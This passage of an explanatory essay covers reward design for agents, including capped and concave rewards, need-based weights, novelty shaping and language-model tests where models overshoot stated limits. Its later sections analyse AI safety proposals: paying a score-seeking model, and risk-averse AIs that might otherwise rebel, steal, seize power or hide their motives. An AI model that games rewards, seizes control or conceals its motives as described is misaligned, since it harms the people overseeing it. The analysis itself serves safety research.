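| 50th | 0 | almost 0 | −79 |

The setpoint is the closest to hunger, but a penalty for excess makes less sense for praise than for food. Once the robot has had its ten compliments, it loses reward every time its owner thanks it, so if she is easily pleased, it could do better by leaving crumbs on the floor to avoid her thanks. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives two objectives for an agent's accumulated reward. One penalises distance from the setpoint in either direction, like Keramati and Gutkin's drive, and the other penalises only shortfalls. The second suits praise better because it gives the robot no reason to avoid an eleventh compliment.

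Whichever formula the designer picks, the robot has to sense its running total of compliments, because the reward for the next one depends on that total. The total also has to fall again, or the robot would permanently stop seeking praise after ten compliments. Resetting the total at midnight would bring the appetite back all at once, while letting it decay gradually would be more like hunger. An animal's metabolism sets how fast hunger returns, but the designer has to choose both the limit on praise and how fast the appetite for it returns.

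Capping every reward might also make an agent less intelligent. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes Harry Klopf's 1982 argument that theories about minimising deviations from a preferred level are too limiting to explain intelligence. He preferred a theory in which agents maximise open-ended objectives. Even if he was right, a designer can cap the reward for praise and leave the reward for learning open-ended, so his argument is a weak reason to leave approval without a limit.

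### Why a plain sum can neglect a goal

Most designers combine rewards by adding them up. Suppose a robot can spend its day earning either 100 for approval and 0 for housework, or 45 for each. The first option has the higher sum, 100 to 90. If the designer takes the square root of each total before adding, the second option scores higher, about 13.4 to 10.

| Rule | 100 and 0 | 45 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
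| Sum | 100 | 90 |
| Sum of square roots | 10 | 13.4 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 45 |

The square root works because it is concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. It has to apply to each reward separately, since the root of the sum still favours the lopsided day, by 10 to 9.5. The last rule in the table treats the two rewards as goods that are nearly worthless without each other, which *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) compares to left and right shoes. The paper also describes a rule from Vamplew and colleagues that considers performance only after safety goals reach a threshold.

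The point at which the designer takes the square root can change which behavior scores higher. Suppose the robot could earn 100 for approval in one hour and 100 for housework in the next, or 45 for each in both hours. Alternating is clearly better, since it earns 100 of each reward over the two hours, while the even split earns 90 of each. Adding the square roots of the two-hour totals preserves this ranking, by 20 to about 19. But if the designer takes the square roots every hour and then adds them, the even split wins by 26.8 to 20, and the robot keeps interrupting its housework to seek approval.

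A concave rule also needs a meaningful zero, which a reward model trained on human choices doesn't have. If every score rises by 100, the lopsided day's scores become 200 and 100, whose square roots add up to 24.14, while the balanced day's become 145 and 145, whose square roots add up to 24.08. The lopsided day now has the higher total, so the robot goes back to neglecting the housework.

The same issue arises in chatbot training. According to Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, developers often average several rewards without accounting for how the rewards depend on one another. They propose transforming the rewards with functions modelled on economists' utility functions. Under an average, enough friendliness can make up for any amount of inaccuracy. With a concave function,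 each further loss of accuracy takes more friendliness to offset, although the designer still chooses how quickly that amount grows.

### Weights that follow need

Another approach keeps the plain sum but lets the weights change. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, divide the reward into types, such as food and water, and give each type a weight m that depends on the animal's present need:

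r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

The agent learns a separate value function for each type, ignoring the weights. When it has to act, it combines them:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose a mouse at the left-hand end of the corridor has learned that walking right leads to cheese, with a food value of 8.1, and walking left leads to praise, with a praise value of 10. With both weights at 1, it goes left. If the weight on praise drops to 0.5 because the mouse has had plenty, praise is worth 5 and the mouse goes right. It doesn't have to relearn anything, and it still knows where to find praise when the weight recovers.

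Real animals can change their preferences this quickly. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues describe, rats learned to associate one lever with sugary juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. When the experimenters put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. An agent with a single stored value for each lever would have had to taste the salt again before changing its preference. Planning could also explain the switch, but Millidge and colleagues point out that even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust to their needs, and many researchers think such planning takes place in the cortex.

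The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some types of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings in which different pictures predicted juice or banana, and found some neurons that favoured juice and others that favoured banana. They call the test preliminary, and the recordings covered only 19 neurons in one monkey.

The method has two limits that follow from its equations. First, the combined value is exact only for the behaviour the agent followed while learning. In one demonstration, agents learned by wandering at random around a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward. Their combined values show what random wandering would earn under new weights, which is a useful guide but may not identify the best plan. Second, the sum applies the current weights to the whole future. A robot meant to seek only one more compliment would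 therefore value a room of a hundred admirers as though all hundred compliments counted.

The equations also don't specify the weights. Separate values make a weight easy to change, but something else has to set it. Hunger can set the weight on food, but the weight on praise needs its own rule, such as the leaking total described above.

### Novelty that guides learning and then cancels

A designer often wants a novelty bonus to affect how an agent learns without affecting what it ends up doing. Potential-based shaping can achieve this, but the potential has to change over time, since a place becomes less novel with each visit. If Φₜ is the potential at step t, the bonus is

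Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ

Over a run of N steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted bonuses add up to γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the run, the total is −Φ₀ whatever the agent did in between.

Suppose a mouse's own cell has a potential of 0.1, a new room has a potential of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Entering the room earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and returning home earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.91. After discounting, the trip leaves the mouse 0.02 worse off. When the mouse leaves, the designer has to subtract the potential the room had when the mouse entered. If the potential falls to 0.71 while the mouse is inside and the designer subtracts only that, the room's potential no longer cancels out and the mouse keeps part of the bonus.

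In runs that end, and only in those, a designer can also give an ordinary novelty bonus throughout the run and cancel the total with a penalty on the last step. If the mouse earns bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on its first three steps, their discounted total is about 1.65. A penalty of 2.27 on the fourth and last step cancels them, because discounting reduces it to about 1.65.

With either method, the designer doesn't need to know what novelty is worth, because the bonus cancels whatever its weight. The bonus can still speed up learning, since a mouse that has just discovered a room hasn't yet learned that the bonus will later be subtracted. A mouse that fully anticipated the subtraction would explore only if exploring led to other rewards. Shaping therefore suits agents that should seek novelty as a means to other rewards, and would be the wrong choice for a household robot that should stay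 curious for years.

The same arithmetic could discourage a robot from repeatedly causing problems to earn praise for fixing them. If the potential is the owner's current satisfaction, the robot gains reward when she becomes happier and loses it when she becomes less happy, so hiding her keys and then finding them earns nothing overall. But her satisfaction would then have no lasting effect on what the robot should do, so the robot would need another reward for cleaning.

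### Agents that had to stop eating

Pihlakas tested whether standard learning agents can keep to a target level. The agents were placed on a grid of 25 squares with food. In one task they scored points for eating. In another they also lost points when their food level was too low or too high, and a third task added drink. He trained three common algorithms with three network designs each, for about a million steps, and tested them on layouts they had not seen. For comparison, he ran an agent that acted at random and one that followed hand-written rules. He also tested a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, but his budget allowed only one trial per task.

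| Task | Random | Best of nine trained agents | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food near its target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink near their targets | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best agents were almost perfect at eating without limit but no better than chance at eating the right amount. Even when training and testing used the same layout, the best score on the food target rose only to −72.91. Simple rules did well, so the task was possible.

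Some of the scores suggest that the agents starved rather than ate too much. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. On fixed layouts, one of the algorithms averaged the same −92.75 in two of its three versions with one need, and −185.50 in all three with both. An agent that never eats declines in the same way every time, whereas overeating should produce scores that vary with how soon the agent finds the food.

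Despite this failure, agents can learn from need-based rewards. The simulated four-legged animals in Yoshida and colleagues' diet experiment learned to regulate two nutrients, though they trained for up to 150 million steps and earned a reward for every fall in drive. Pihlakas also warns that averages can mislead, because in some experiments one type of agent did notably well in 95% of its trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

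### Language models with two levels to watch

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on the arithmetic alone, without a map. At each step, the model received its current level, its latest rewards and the full history, then replied with the amount to consume. The level also drifted at random, falling by 1 per step on average. Each unit consumed added 1 to the reward, but once the level was more than 10 away from its target, every unit of distance subtracted 10 per step. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each completed ten runs of 100 steps.

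Both models largely succeeded when they had one level to control, but with two independent levels, both sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within range for 41 steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource and finished 227 units over. In another run, the problem started at step 8. By step 99, the model was consuming 325 units at a time and was almost 11,000 units above its target, so it earned 325 for consumption and lost more than 100,000 for the excess.

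In another task, which had no target level, the models divided ten units per step between two goals. Each goal's reward was logarithmic, so units always added more reward when they went to the goal with the lower total. Imbalance between the totals also brought a penalty. After ten steps of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave every unit to the first goal until the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. On the last step, the ten units added about 0.9 to the reward, when they would have added 6.3 on the other goal, and the imbalance penalty subtracted 460. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance, but some runs still failed.

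Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. They suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, that developers may have trained them on linear sums of rewards, or that the models may be imitating their own recent answers. The worst run fits the last explanation well, because the amounts consumed near the end were 310, 315, 320 and 325, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to consume more.

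*BioBlue* tested two models from 2024 that are much weaker than current ones, and it describes selected failures without giving overall success rates. The models only read about the rewards and were not trained on them. The study therefore shows that a model can understand a stated limit, obey it for dozens of steps and then ignore it, but it didn't test the effect of training with a concave or capped reward, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend trying.

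### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

A stopping point may also be useful when training has already gone wrong. Suppose training has led a language model to seek high scores from whoever grades its work, which its developers never intended. Some safety researchers propose giving it the scores. Its drive resembles hunger. People who have enough to eat can still behave decently, but hunger can drive almost anyone to steal when they don't. A high score or a word of approval takes almost no resources to give, so withholding it would create a conflict for no good reason.

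To find out how much reward is enough, developers could offer the model a choice between a guaranteed score and a gamble on a higher one, and raise the guaranteed score until the model prefers it. They would then give it that score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. With its score assured, the model might have less reason to cheat on work that nobody can check, and its other motives, such as helpfulness, might have more influence.

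This depends on what else the model wants. If nine-tenths of its motivation is a wish for high scores and the rest is a wish for power, satisfying the first leaves the second to drive its behavior, although the model would still have its scores to lose. A satisfied model might also do less work. If developers then trained it to try harder, they might raise the score it needed, much as a robot's target might rise with each day's compliments.

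Guaranteeing a reward may not satisfy a model's desire for approval. A guaranteed thank-you can satisfy a model that wants to receive the words, but not one that wants people to think well of it, because guaranteed thanks are not evidence of what people think. And if every further compliment is worth as much to the model as the last, no amount will be enough. This approach works only for wants that already have a limit or that developers can train to have one.

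### Why a capped reward may not cap behaviour

An agent whose reward is capped can still try to make the maximum more certain. Suppose a robot's reward can't exceed 1, and the robot has a 0.99 chance of staying at that level. Taking control of the building's power supply would raise the chance to 0.999. The gain is only 0.009, but if nothing in the reward offsets it, the robot should take control. It could then look for a way to reach 0.9999.

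The gain can be much larger for an agent that gives more weight to future rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step at the cap and has a 1% chance per step of permanently losing that reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted total is about 9.2, and reducing the risk to 0.1% raises it to 9.9. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same reduction raises the total from 91 to 500. Limiting each step's reward therefore does little to restrain an agent that gives substantial weight to distant rewards.

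One reply is that a small incentive is easy to outweigh. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. In the single-step example, a penalty of 0.01 for taking control would stop the robot. But the designer needs a way to measure control, and a penalty based on an obvious measure, empowerment, would also apply when the robot picks up a useful tool. Another option is to have the robot accept the first plan it finds with at least a 0.99 chance of success and stop searching. This prevents endless improvement, but that first plan might be drastic.

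A stronger reply is that seizing control is risky, and an agent near its cap has a lot to lose. If failure would leave the robot with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 0.99/0.999, or about 99.1%. An agent with no cap, for which success would be worth a thousand times its present situation, should try if its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which sets out MacAskill and Thornley's proposal in detail, develops this reply. It applies a saturating curve to the AI's wealth w, because money and computing power help with almost any goal:

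u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here α sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It should cooperate for a payment of x dollars if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. If the AI valued every dollar equally, people would have to offer nearly all of what it could win by rebelling. More generally, some payment is enough whenever the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

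A sharper curve can make an AI less safe. Suppose the AI can either steal, with a 99% chance of getting $10, or cooperate, with a 51% chance of getting $394. When α is 0.01, stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating is worth 0.50, so the AI cooperates. When α is 0.1, stealing is worth 0.63, more than cooperating, so the AI steals. An agent that reaches its cap too easily cares about little except certainty, so the original objection applies to it too.

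The reply also fails for an AI whose rebellion would almost surely succeed. Forethought accepts this and aims the proposal at earlier systems, which could admit to bad motives in return for payment or help make later systems safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning that a failed rebellion gives. The answer was that an AI paid to reveal its motives would give the same warning without the damage. That seems right for an AI that wants little besides the payment, but one that also wanted power would have a reason to hide its motives.

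*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* also points out that developers would have to train this caution on low-stakes gambles, using sums they can afford, while safety depends on how the AI behaves when the stakes are astronomically high. Unlike a formula whose curve flattens at every scale, a trained network may have learned to be careful only with small amounts of money.
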